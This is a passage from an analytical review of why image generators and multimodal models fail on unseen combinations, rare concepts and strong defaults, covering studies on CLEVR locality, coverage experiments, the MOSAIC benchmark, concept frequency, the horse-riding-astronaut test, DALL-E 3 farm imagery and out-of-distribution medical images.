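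p(x | c₁, …, cₖ) = p(x[rest] | no condition) · p(x[M₁] | c₁) · … · p(x[Mₖ] | cₖ)

The logarithm of this product is a sum, and pixel i appears in only one of its terms. The gradient at that pixel therefore depends only on the pixels in its own set and the one condition that controls them. A fourth object adds a factor without changing the first three, so a network that has learned this score from scenes with up to three objects can draw more than three.

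Bradley tested this on CLEVR scenes by giving a U-Net the locations of the objects and asking for more objects than any training scene contained. Three versions of the model had the same architecture and training images but received the locations in different forms. The first received a grid over the image with every object marked in its cell, the second received the same grid with only one randomly chosen object marked, and the third received a list of coordinates in random order. For each model, the table gives the largest number of objects for which it succeeded at least sometimes at that number and every smaller one. A classifier judged success on 1,024 samples per setting.

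| Form of the condition | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, all objects marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked, locality enforced | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of coordinates, locality enforced | not tested | 9 | not tested |

Only the first model went well beyond its training scenes, and its scores depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby locations. In the other two, the score at a pixel also depended on distant locations. This correlation could have had other causes, so Bradley rebuilt the two failing models with an architecture that enforces local scores. Trained on the same scenes, both then reached nine objects. This is good evidence that locality is enough for drawing extra objects at specified locations.

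Most prompts do not divide an image into separate regions. "Watercolour" and "night" each affect every pixel. The equivalence also holds if the separate parts are features in an invertible re-encoding of the image, so style and content can each have their own features. In SDXL, a public text-to-image model, Bradley found that scores depended on nearby pixels but were mostly not limited to a few conditions. Bradley also found evidence of the expected pattern in the network's internal features. The architectural test was done on the simple scenes, so the link between this pattern and success on new prompts is less certain for SDXL.

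### Abilities that multiply

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) had earlier tracked how the ability to combine concepts develops during training. Each image showed one object, which was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training set contained four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one attribute. A small blue triangle was therefore two changes away from the nearest training example.

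The U-Net learned the trained combinations first. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to draw missing combinations that differed from a trained one in a single property. Around the 40th, it rather suddenly began to draw small blue triangles. Colour was the last of the three properties it got right, and until then it kept drawing small triangles in red, the majority colour in training.

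Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple model. Suppose a combination needs n separate abilities, each with probability p of being learned at any step and never forgotten afterwards. The probability that the model has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, a single ability has a 64% chance of being present after 20 steps and an 87% chance after 40. The chance that three abilities are all present is 26% after 20 steps and 66% after 40. However, the number of steps needed grows slowly with n. Reaching a 90% chance takes 45 steps for one ability, 58 for two, 72 for four and 85 for eight.

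The scores rise suddenly partly because Okawa and colleagues multiply the accuracies for shape, colour and size. Adding the three gives a smoother rise over the same period. They consider the smoother curve misleading, and a red triangle is indeed no use to someone who asked for a small blue one. But the sharp curve is not evidence that anything changed abruptly inside the network.

In another experiment, they again trained on four of the eight combinations, but replaced the small red circle with the small blue triangle, so the only small objects in training were triangles. When asked for a small circle, red or blue, the model drew a small triangle. Both training sets cover half of the combinations and contain every value, but only the earlier one includes two kinds of image that differ in size alone. Later training on the missing large blue triangles did not correct the error, and later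 training on small circles made the model forget what it had learned about other combinations.

On photographs of faces labelled by gender, hair colour and smile, the combinations left out of training mostly appeared in the same order, starting with those closest to the trained combinations. One appeared before some of the trained combinations did. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of women in the data.

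### Coverage counts for more than repetition

Okawa and colleagues had only eight combinations, which left little room to vary coverage. Sethi and colleagues varied it systematically in the Visual Generative Lab. They trained each model on 15,000 images of four shapes in eight colours, and changed how many of the 32 combinations the images showed. The models drew 38.4% of the missing combinations correctly when trained on 8, 89.6% when trained on 16, and 100% when trained on 24. Accuracy rose even though the number of images per combination fell from 1,875 to 625. Increasing the total from 5,000 to 15,000 images at the same coverage brought no consistent gain.

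They then repeated the test with more shapes and colours. Accuracy was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% when it appeared in four, and 100% when it appeared in six or more. Twelve settings are too few to tell whether the number of colours per shape matters more than the total number of combinations. Results at low coverage also varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points at the lowest coverage.

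Sethi and colleagues also tested other pairs of skills, with six runs for each pair. The table shows accuracy on missing combinations for the weaker skill in each pair, or for both skills where accuracy was low for both.

| Pair | Skill scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and count | count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Position and size | size | 46.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
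| Position and shape | shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | rotation | 5.6% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Size and shape | size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| Shape and count | count | 69.6% | 83.7% | 46.4% |

These figures are weaker evidence for coverage than the fixed-budget experiment. Every combination came with the same number of images, so higher coverage also meant more images and more training steps. The rise in count accuracy from 38.2% to 97.4%, all of which occurs between 50% and 75% coverage, therefore combines several causes. The coverage figures are also nominal, because the researchers added combinations wherever a value would otherwise have been missing. In the smallest grid, shape and count, a nominal 25% was actually 50%.

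Size and shape interfere because a radius of 10 pixels means something different for a circle than for a triangle. The model has to learn a conversion that depends on the shape, so the two conditions do not act on separate parts of the image. At 75% coverage, two thirds of the size errors were triangles of radius 12 that came out about 8% too large.

Shape and count is the only pair for which higher coverage improved neither skill. The training images showed objects in a row with small gaps between them, but in 79% of the samples for missing combinations at 75% coverage, the objects ran together. The scoring counts merged objects as having the wrong shape, which lowers the shape score, but the merging is a real error because the training images kept the objects apart. Each object's outline might depend on a neighbour only a few pixels away, a case of overlapping influence, although Sethi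 and colleagues did not test this.

### When one skill leaves its range

If a model had learned its skills as separate factors, a request with one value out of range would impair only that skill. Sethi and colleagues found that this holds for most skills. In models trained on position and size, position accuracy stayed at 100% when the requested size was untrained. An untrained rotation did not affect position either, although the arrows nearly always pointed in the closest trained direction.

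Position was the exception. When the requested position lay beyond the trained columns, accuracy on sizes inside the trained range fell from nearly 100% to 8.9%, and accuracy on trained rotations fell to 54.4%. In a model trained on four skills, shape accuracy fell from 100% to 32.0% and size accuracy to 79.5%, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. Most of the shape errors were malformed objects that matched none of the four shapes. Shape accuracy fell in all three runs that tested it, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the four-skill result comes from one training run and the two runs with three skills gave 20.4% and 59.9%.

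A plausible reason is that position determines which pixels the other conditions act on. A network that has never drawn an edge in the right-hand column may draw a poor one there, whatever shape the user requests. Colour is less affected because a badly drawn shape can still have the right colour.

### Scenes with several objects

The models in the Visual Generative Lab drew one object or several of the same shape. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) also covers scenes that combine different objects. The researchers built MOSAIC, which generates photorealistic images of spheres and cubes seen from above, and trained models of about 90 million parameters from scratch on these images. They conditioned the models on category codes instead of text and used separately trained classifiers to evaluate the models' images.

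MOSAIC has three tasks. In attribution, a sphere and a cube each take one of ten colours. In spatial relations, a coloured sphere lies in one of ten directions from a brown one. In counting, the scene contains one to ten spheres, whose colour can also vary. Each task gives a ten-by-ten grid of combinations. Jeong and colleagues removed one, three, five or eight diagonals of the grid from training. A diagonal contains every row and every column once, so removing one takes away one combination for each value but leaves every value in the training data.

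Accuracy on the removed combinations fell as more diagonals were removed, in all three tasks and at every dataset size from 10,000 to 100,000 images. It fell least for attribution, more for counting, and most sharply for spatial relations. With half the combinations missing, errors in color and count were usually close to the request, such as a red or blue object instead of a purple one, or a count that was off by one. Errors in direction were scattered around the circle. Longer training didn't help, because accuracy levelled off for both seen and unseen combinations.

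Counting was difficult even with no combinations removed from the training data. Models trained on 2,000 images were almost always right because they reproduced their training images. With 10,000 or 50,000 images, they could no longer copy everything, and accuracy dropped sharply. It recovered at 100,000, and this pattern was similar whether or not low counts dominated the data. Accuracy on attribution and spatial relations stayed above 90% throughout. When Jeong and colleagues added extra objects to those two tasks, accuracy at 10,000 images also fell, though less than for counting, so crowded scenes account for part of the difficulty with counting.

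At the intermediate sizes, counting accuracy rose early in training and then fell while the training loss kept improving. Between steps 2,000 and 20,000, one model trained on 10,000 images increasingly drew too few spheres, though its pictures stayed sharp. Even at its most accurate, it drew single spheres correctly every time but groups of ten only 44% of the time. This contradicts Okawa and colleagues' assumption that a model never forgets an ability. As with the count models of Sethi and colleagues, the loss was a poor indicator of whether the number was right.

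Placing the objects in fixed sectors around a circle made counting much easier. In a version with cars on textured backgrounds, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 99.2% with 10,000 training images, and from 87.2% to 99.8% with 100,000. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the simpler spatial structure, but the layout also changes the task. One object always occupies the first sector, two objects occupy the first and second, and so on, so a model can get seven right by filling the same seven sectors every time, without keeping track of how many objects it has drawn elsewhere. For unseen combinations, the layout improved counts and directions slightly but made colours worse once about half the grid was missing, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

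Jeong and colleagues also checked some of these findings under less artificial conditions. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large public text-to-image model, on about 1,500 captioned images with realistic backgrounds. Accuracy improved on spatial relations but got worse on counting, although the training loss fell for both. The test prompts repeated the training prompts, so this result concerns the instability of counting rather than new combinations. In another experiment, models trained from scratch had to draw pairs of objects, such as a dog and a bench, that never appeared together in training. Accuracy again fell as more pairs were left out of the training data, and the models often drew only one object.

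### Why earlier studies found success

Jeong and colleagues contrast their results with successes on single objects, such as those in the study by Okawa and colleagues and a 2024 study of hidden capabilities by Park and colleagues. They attribute these successes to the studies' use of continuous attributes, such as exact colour values, which cover the space of combinations densely. Real prompts mostly involve separate categories and several objects.

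This can't be the whole explanation, because Sethi and colleagues used categorical shapes and colours, and their models still reached 100% on missing combinations when each shape had appeared in at least six colours. In MOSAIC, each colour has nine partners when one diagonal is missing, five when five are missing and two when eight are missing. The steep losses therefore occur roughly where single-object models also become unreliable, so some of the apparent conflict comes from a difference in coverage.

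The position of the gaps also differs. Sethi and colleagues chose the missing combinations at random, while Jeong and colleagues removed neighbouring diagonals, so their gaps form a continuous band. With five diagonals removed, red spheres appear only between 36° and 198° around the brown sphere. Each of the other colours has a gap of the same width, shifted by one or more steps. Generating a red sphere at 270° is therefore close to extrapolation for red, even though other colours appeared there. Counts have similar bands, with red appearing only in groups of two to six.

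For attribution, the order of the colour list is arbitrary, so a band of neighbouring colours has no such meaning. The ranking of the three tasks may therefore partly reflect how the gaps were arranged. Jeong and colleagues report no comparison with scattered gaps, but Okawa and colleagues' two training sets had equal coverage and gave opposite results, which is a reason to expect that the arrangement matters.

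The first diagonal causes a related problem in the experiment with pairs of objects. Each pair on it contains two objects of the same kind, such as two laptops, so removing the diagonal removes every example of a repeated object. This leaves a larger gap than removing ten unrelated pairs would. A model that then draws only one laptop may never have learned to repeat an object.

### Is composition a fundamental limit?

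Jeong and colleagues conclude that poor compositional generalization is a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models, which they say lack mechanisms for composing several objects. Some evidence supports this. Smaller and larger models showed the same fall in counting performance. Replacing the U-Net's condition encoder with one that kept the concepts clearly separate raised accuracy on new combinations only slightly, so the encoder alone does not explain the poor generalization.

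Bradley's comparison of conditions is the best evidence against the view that diffusion itself prevents composition. Two diffusion models with the same architecture were trained on the same scenes of one to three objects. The model that received locations as a list managed three objects, while the one that received them as a grid managed seven. Enforcing local scores raised the first model to nine. MOSAIC's results are also evidence against a fixed limit, since accuracy on unseen combinations improved with more training images in every task. With a diffusion transformer, using a pretrained text encoder also improved accuracy noticeably.

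Jeong and colleagues could fairly reply that Bradley's models receive the location of each object, whereas a user who asks for seven spheres usually leaves their arrangement to the model. When the locations are given, each region of the image depends on its own condition. When only the number is given, whether a sphere belongs in one corner depends on how many there are everywhere else, so the distribution does not split into separate regions. Spatial relations also link different parts of the image, because the right place for a red sphere depends on where the brown one is, while a colour concerns only the object that has it. This fits the finding that attribution is the easiest of MOSAIC's tasks, though it doesn't explain why spatial relations are harder than counting.

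The evidence suggests that small models that have to arrange several objects themselves generalize poorly when large, continuous parts of the grid are missing. It does not establish a limit on diffusion models in general. Measuring how much of the problem is due to the missing layout would require training models with and without stated locations, with the same diagonals held out, which neither Bradley nor Jeong and colleagues did.

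## Rare concepts and strong defaults

If a training set contains no red triangles, a model has no examples of them to learn from. A request for a wine glass filled to the brim faces a further obstacle, because the training data contain many wine glasses that are not full. OpenRouter's *Media benchmarks* tests this request because almost every photograph of wine shows a glass about a third full. A model may have learned what wine glasses look like and what "full" usually means, and still draw a partly filled one.

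### One word against a strong association

Suppose a training set has 100,000 photographs of wine glasses, and 100 of them show a glass filled to the brim. The word "full" appears in half of the captions for those 100. It also appears in 2% of the captions for the other 99,900, because people write "full-bodied red" or describe a large pour as a full glass. The captions containing "full" therefore describe 50 brim-full glasses and 1,998 ordinary ones. A model that had perfectly learned how these captions and images go together would draw a brim-full glass only 2.4% of the time when prompted with "full".

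In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds after the word = odds before the word × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often the word accompanies the unusual picture than the usual one. Here the ratio is 50% / 2% = 25, and the odds go from 1 in 999 to about 1 in 40. The word makes a full glass about 24 times more likely, but the default still wins.

A more specific phrase, such as "filled to the brim", could have a ratio in the thousands, because few people use it to caption an ordinary glass. But if the phrase occurs in only a few dozen captions, it contributes almost nothing to the average training error, so the network may never learn its ratio accurately. Rarity therefore lowers a concept's odds before the phrase is taken into account, and also makes the phrase's effect harder to learn.

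### What guidance can correct

Guidance at scale ω follows the gradient of log p(x) + ω log p(c | x), which amounts to raising the likelihood ratio to the power ω. The table gives the resulting probability of a brim-full glass for the same starting odds of 1 in 999.

| Likelihood ratio | ω = 1 | ω = 3 | ω = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.4% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.15% | 0.34% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
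| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0006% |

Moderate guidance reverses the default when the model has learned a clear link between the word and the unusual picture. It has little effect when the link is weak and none when there is no link. Real samplers follow this arithmetic only roughly, because they combine scores computed on noisy images step by step. Very strong guidance can lower accuracy, as it did in the size experiments of Sethi and colleagues.

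If the ratio is below 1, stronger guidance makes the error more likely. The ratio may well be below 1 when a prompt asks for something to be left out, such as "techno without drums". Music captions mostly mention drums when the track has them, so a music generator that responds to "drums" but hardly at all to "without" would treat the prompt as a request for drums.

### How performance rises with frequency

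In the largest study of concept frequency, *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted how often each appeared in five training collections, the largest with about 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model detected it in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models, which match images with text, and 24 text-to-image models.

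Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency f:

performance ≈ a + b log₁₀ f

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore goes with the same gain, b. If concepts with 1,000 examples score five points more than concepts with 100, a further five-point gain takes 10,000 examples, and the next takes 100,000. The phrase "exponential data" in the title refers to this growth in the number of examples needed.

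Udandarao and colleagues checked this trend in CLIP in two ways. They removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million, and they analysed models trained on 30 million purely synthetic image-text pairs. In both cases, the models still did better on frequent concepts.

The evidence on generation is weaker. The main text-to-image result uses an automatic aesthetic score, averaged over prompts from eight datasets, and a picture of the wrong bird can score well if it is attractive. Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for human ratings and for an automatic measure of how well image and text match, but that measure relies on CLIP, which is itself worse on rare concepts. They also averaged the scores of concepts with similar frequencies before plotting them, which hides how much individual concepts differ.

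The comparison is between different concepts, and nobody tested the effect of adding examples of a single concept. Rare concepts could also be harder for other reasons. Many are species that closely resemble a more common relative, and those would be hard to draw however often they appeared in training. MOSAIC is another reason for caution, because scene complexity affected counting there more than an imbalance in the counts did.

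More than two thirds of the concepts in the classification tests had negligible frequencies relative to the size of the training collections. Concept frequencies in four of the collections correlated at 0.63 to 0.97, so switching from one web collection to another would not fill many gaps. Udandarao and colleagues tested models on 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the worm snake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these than on ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 object categories, although the gap narrowed for larger models. Three image generators, all based on or related to Stable Diffusion, often drew the wrong thing when prompted for an ocarina or a bird called the chuck-will's-widow. All three generators are now old, and the main evidence on them is a selection of example pictures.

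### Familiar things that generators leave out

In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find concepts rather than choosing them in advance, as Udandarao and colleagues had to. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a web collection of over five billion image-caption pairs, and generated a new image from each caption with each of four models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky.

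An image-recognition network, DINOv2, then turned every real and generated image into a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites such a list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, broke it down into concepts. Its dictionary had 32,000 entries, which the autoencoder learned from images without anyone naming them. For each concept k, Bohacek and colleagues compared the average activation in the real images, mₖ, with the average in the generated ones, m′ₖ:

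δ(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(mₖ − m′ₖ))

A δ of 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

All four models suppressed some concepts and made others too prominent, with a longer tail on the suppressed side. This gives a negative skewness, which ranged from −0.23 for Kandinsky to −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the plain white areas of documents. Palm trees, wooden backgrounds and heavy shadows under animals were too prominent.

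The two versions of Stable Diffusion had similar blind spots, with a correlation of 0.82 between their δ values. The δ values of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had correlations of only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Kandinsky, for instance, left out a pan that the other three models drew. All four models learned from LAION-5B, so the training data cannot fully explain these differences.

Rare concepts tended to have larger discrepancies, especially when they were suppressed, though Bohacek and colleagues show this in a plot and give no coefficient. Averages for rare concepts are noisy in a sample of 10,000 images, which would enlarge their discrepancies in both directions. Rarity is an unlikely explanation for the missing white paper, which is common. Caption writers may not mention some suppressed concepts because they take them for granted, which would leave the model few words to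 connect with them. But in at least one of the document examples, the caption did mention the white background, and all four models still failed to draw it.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on human preferences lowered its median difference from the real images and reduced variation. Other researchers have targeted rare concepts specifically, using losses that balance concepts during training (evaluated on Inert-CompBench) and special sampling methods (evaluated on RareBench).

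### A horse riding an astronaut

The best-known test of a default is to prompt an image generator for a horse riding an astronaut, the reverse of a familiar picture. In 2022, image generators drew an astronaut riding a horse very well, and Google's Imagen was at least as good at it as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had made the scene famous. In *Image generation*, the psychologist Gary Marcus recalls four attempts to get Imagen to draw the reverse, all of which failed. He compares the prompt to the newspaper joke that "man bites dog" is news because it is rare.

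Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, then got the right picture from Imagen by rewording the prompt. One version put the horse on the astronaut's shoulders. Marcus, in *Horse rides astronaut*, treats this success as the strongest evidence against the model. His argument has five steps:

1. Imagen draws an astronaut riding a horse, but fails when the prompt swaps the two.
2. Both prompts contain the same words and differ only in who rides whom.
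3. Imagen is able to draw the reversed scene, because a reworded prompt produces it.
4. The fault therefore lies in the connection between language and image, which does not reliably capture who does what to whom.
5. Understanding a sentence requires capturing that, so Imagen does not understand its prompts.

Step 3 rules out the idea that the scene was too strange to draw. Step 4 is less certain, because two faults would produce the same pictures. If the text encoder ignores word order, both prompts give the model the same condition, and the likelihood ratio for the reversed scene is 1. If the encoder registers word order weakly, the ratio is a little above 1, and the model still draws the default scene. Rewording the prompt helps in both cases, because few captions of ordinary riders contain "on the shoulders of".

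Four pictures are too few to separate these faults, because a model that succeeded 30% of the time would still have a 24% chance of failing four times in a row. Running both prompts several hundred times would help, since only a model that registers word order would draw the reversed scene more often for the reversed prompt. Testing pairs without a strong default, such as a cat chasing a dog and a dog chasing a cat, would also help, because a model that mixes those up has a problem with roles in general.

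Later models have done better. *It's like déjà vu all over again* describes Marcus's test of Google's Gemini, which took several rounds of prompting and got one of the last three pictures right. He took this as a sign that compositionality had not improved. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse on top of an astronaut, who was riding a pelican on a bicycle, along with the prompt, which asked for exactly that stack. The model added a road sign and gave the astronaut prehensile toes, but it put the riders in the right order. Neither four failures nor one picture on social media can establish a success rate, and people post the pictures that amuse them. The original prompt has also been famous since 2022, so newer training data may well contain horses riding astronauts, though probably not the full stack in Willison's picture.

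It is better to fix the prompts before a test than to pick them afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a bet on prompts agreed in advance, between the blogger Scott Alexander and a reader who thought that truly solving the problem would take something close to human-level AI. The prompts included a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, and they were to be tested on the best model available on 1 June 2025. Alexander claims to have won. Several of the prompts test whether a model gives each attribute to the right object, but none reverses a familiar scene as Marcus's does.

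Results on unusual objects are mixed. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) repeated older prompts with ChatGPT in July 2025. ChatGPT correctly drew a violin with strings but no bridge, whereas in November 2024 it had included the bridge in all three attempts. It failed to draw a coffee cup with many holes, even after two corrections. ChatGPT wrote that a cup with open holes would leak and described the picture as a contradiction, so the knowledge was available in text but was not reflected in the image.

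Few systematic comparisons have tested the newest models on such prompts. OpenRouter's wine glass test is part of a set that covers 39 image models, according to Thomas in *Image Benchmarks*, but visitors judge the pictures themselves by viewing them side by side. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) scores 18 models, with GPT Image 2 in first place, and finds that they share five weaknesses. One of these is contact between objects, which any picture of riding has to show. The clearest evidence is still the clock test in *It's Always 10:10*, which most current models failed. Strong defaults therefore persist in 2026, though no longer in every model.

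Another objection to Marcus is that people rely on defaults too. A hurried reader can misread "man bites dog" as "dog bites man", and most people asked to sketch a glass of wine would not fill it to the top. This weakens step 5 if a single mistake counts as proof. But a person who has misread the sentence usually gets it right once someone points out the mistake, so failures that persist after a correction, like the coffee cup, are stronger evidence.

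Step 5 also treats understanding as something a system either has or lacks. Imagen's failures are decent evidence that it did not use word order reliably when a default opposed it. They are little evidence about whether it used word order elsewhere, and no evidence about generators in general, some of which now pass the test. It is also not always clear which part of a newer system is responsible for its success. Many products pass the prompt through a language model before generating the image, and that step can introduce its own defaults.

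### Where the pasture came from

Most dairy cows and pigs in rich countries live indoors. *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk, 2025) tests whether OpenAI's DALL-E 3 shows this when asked for pictures of farms. Earlier researchers had predicted that it would not, because public image collections mostly show farm animals outdoors.

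GPT-4 expanded a user's prompt into a longer description before DALL-E 3 received it, a step that OpenAI added partly to reduce bias. Sheng and colleagues therefore ran each prompt both on its own and with a sentence from OpenAI's documentation asking the system to use the prompt unchanged. They recorded the rewritten prompts so they could check whether the sentence had worked. They generated 100 images for each of 48 prompts, or 4,800 in total. GPT-4o labeled each image as outdoor, indoor or unclear, and Sheng then checked every label by hand and changed 4.8% of them.

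| Request | With normal rewriting | With the request not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A dairy farm | 100% outdoors | 60% indoors |
| A pig farm | 99% outdoors | 96% indoors |
| A typical dairy farm | 100% outdoors | 56% indoors |
| A typical pig farm | 99% outdoors | 82% indoors |
| The reality of most dairy farms | 94% outdoors | 77% outdoors |
| The reality of most pig farms | 91% outdoors | 81% outdoors |

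In the first four rows, the added sentence prevented the rewriting in 99% or 100% of cases, and the cows appeared indoors behind feed barriers and the pigs on concrete floors. In the last two rows, the sentence did not prevent the rewriting, and most of the animals still appeared outside. This pattern is good evidence that the rewriting caused the pasture scenes. Asking explicitly for reality did almost nothing to prevent them. In *guest speaker sky sheng*, visst reproduces one such request and its rewritten version, which describes cows grazing on lush grass near a large red barn.

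DALL-E 3 was following the rewritten prompt here. "A dairy farm" does not specify the housing, but the rewritten prompt repeatedly places the animals outdoors with words such as "pasture" and "grazing". As in the earlier arithmetic, each of these words multiplies the odds of an outdoor scene. The default came from the language model, which may have picked it up from text, OpenAI's instructions or both. OpenAI has not published its full rules for rewriting, so Sheng and colleagues could only speculate about the reason.

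The generator's own defaults were not simply accurate either. Sheng and colleagues also named countries in the prompts. With rewriting, 90% to 100% of the dairy images showed pasture whatever the country. Without it, the two simpler prompts gave these results:

| Farms | Share in the images | Share in reality |
|---|---|---|
| US dairy, with pasture | 4% and 10% | under 3% |
| German dairy, with pasture | 6% and 15% | no current figure |
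| New Zealand dairy, with pasture | 29% and 57% | 99% |
| US pigs, indoors only | 95% and 89% | 98–99% |
| Spanish pigs, indoors only | 84% and 75% | 94.9% |
| Australian pigs, indoors only | 76% and 65% | about 90% |

DALL-E 3 ranked the three dairy countries correctly by how often cows are kept indoors, but it showed far too many New Zealand cows indoors. The rewritten prompts were more accurate for New Zealand. The pictures of indoor farms were also cleaner than real ones, with healthy animals and pigs that still had the curly tails farmers commonly remove. DALL-E 3 could draw indoor farming and often did so unprompted, but its pictures only roughly matched where such farming is common.

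OpenAI's own tests were unlikely to reveal the problem. Sheng and colleagues looked at 8,000 captions that OpenAI had used to test how well DALL-E 3 followed prompts. Of the 93 that involved cattle, 58 described pastoral scenes and 6 described cows in indoor pens. Pigs appeared in only one caption, which was about cooking.

Prompt rewriting also reduced performance outside farming. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds* reports an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,891 participants. Rewriting removed nearly 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2.

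OpenAI has since replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, and IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* notes that it is unclear whether today's version draws farms the same way. Similar defaults do appear in newer systems. Mint's *AI makes rewilding look tame* describes a study in which two geographers at the University of Aberdeen asked several chatbots for pictures of rewilded British landscapes. The chatbots produced gentle valleys with ponies and deer, without decay or predators. They were able to draw a messy, realistic landscape when given detailed instructions about species and habitats. Without a comparison like the one Sheng and colleagues made, nobody can tell whether the tidy version came from the image generator or from a rewritten prompt.

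### Prompts in other languages

An everyday subject can become a rare concept when the prompt is in a less common language. Bohacek and colleagues report that 2.3 billion of the more than five billion captioned images in LAION-5B have English captions, with all other languages sharing the rest. *Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages* (2024) attributes worse images from prompts in other languages to this reliance on English data. Its benchmark, IndicTTI, covers the major literary languages of India, some in more than one script.

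*SoS* (2026) translated English prompts into 13 languages, including Hindi, Finnish and Amharic, and gave them to seven models. It kept the seed fixed, so any difference between two pictures from the same model comes from the wording. Only three of the models officially support any languages besides English, and those three support just a few, so an Amharic prompt is well outside what most of these models were built for, even when it asks for an ordinary photograph.

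*On the Limitations of Cross-Lingual Consistency in Multilingual Text-to-image Generation* (2026) introduces a larger benchmark, LingT2I, with 33,000 prompts in ten languages. The benchmark tests both image content and the text inside images. The paper finds inequality between languages and that outputs vary with the culture associated with each language. All ten languages are widely used, so the benchmark cannot show how models perform in Faroese or Amharic.

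A model can be right to produce different pictures for the same prompt in different languages. If a Japanese prompt for "breakfast" produces rice and soup while the English one produces toast, each picture may be what its user wanted, because the prompt's language is evidence about the right output. But if a prompt for a bicycle produces a temple, the encoder has failed to identify the subject. A benchmark that rewards identical pictures in every language would penalise the breakfast pictures as well as the temple.

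Image models seem to rank much the same whether they are prompted in Chinese or English, the two languages with the most data on the web. *Qwen-Image-Bench* ran its 1,000 prompts in both languages, and the 18 models fell into the same five tiers each time, with the same shared weaknesses. Rankings shifted slightly within the tiers. For example, GPT Image 1.5 overtook Nano Banana 2.0 in English, 60.4 to 59.6. The stable ranking is only weak evidence that the models perform equally well in both languages, because it would look the same if every model did somewhat worse in one of them.

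## Models that write about unfamiliar images

Multimodal language models generate text conditioned partly on images, so an unfamiliar image can be a problem for them, as a prompt in Faroese can be for an image generator. They can name everyday objects in sketches and cartoons, but on some medical images they have done no better than random guessing. Much of the research is about which step causes these errors.

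### From image to answer

*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang et al., 2025) describes the usual model as three parts in sequence. An image encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A connector converts these vectors into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model then processes them with the question and writes an answer. Developers often train the encoder and the language model separately, then tune the parts together on images with questions and answers, a step called instruction tuning.

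Suppose a user uploads a microscope image of tissue and asks whether it shows a tumour. If the encoder produces the same vectors for tumours and healthy tissue, no later part of the model can tell them apart. If the vectors differ, the connector may discard the difference, or the language model may never have learned to associate it with the word "tumour". Even a model that correctly identifies the image's contents may misinterpret the question or lack the fact needed to answer it.

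### Fifteen models on twenty datasets

*On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, CVPR 2025) tested 15 models on 20 datasets without giving them any examples. Eleven of the datasets contain general images, including rotated and recoloured digits, drawings of common objects, wildlife photographs and satellite pictures. The other nine contain medical images or molecules. The table shows average accuracy for four of the models.

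| | General images | Medical and molecular images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 81.6% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4 | 70.9% | 42.6% |
| Claude 3 | 64.6% | 41.4% |
| LLaVA | 64.4% | 48.8% |
| Best earlier result on each dataset | 75.7% | 79.9% |
| Random guessing | 11.5% | 38.3% |

The general images come from different domains, or kinds of image, but may not be out of distribution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included many of these domains. Satellite pictures were hard even for Gemini, which identified 31.2% of them.

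On skin lesions, Gemini scored 57.1% and GPT-4 48.7%, compared with 14.3% for guessing among the seven categories. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they describe the medical and molecular results as nearly random. Some of the lowest scores probably have little to do with the images. A small model called kosmos-2 scored 0% on five tests with two possible answers, where guessing would get about half right, so it was probably giving answers that the scoring did not accept.

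Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the leading models of October 2026. Nobody can say how much of the gap remains until someone runs the same tests on the newer models.

### Three explanations for the medical failures

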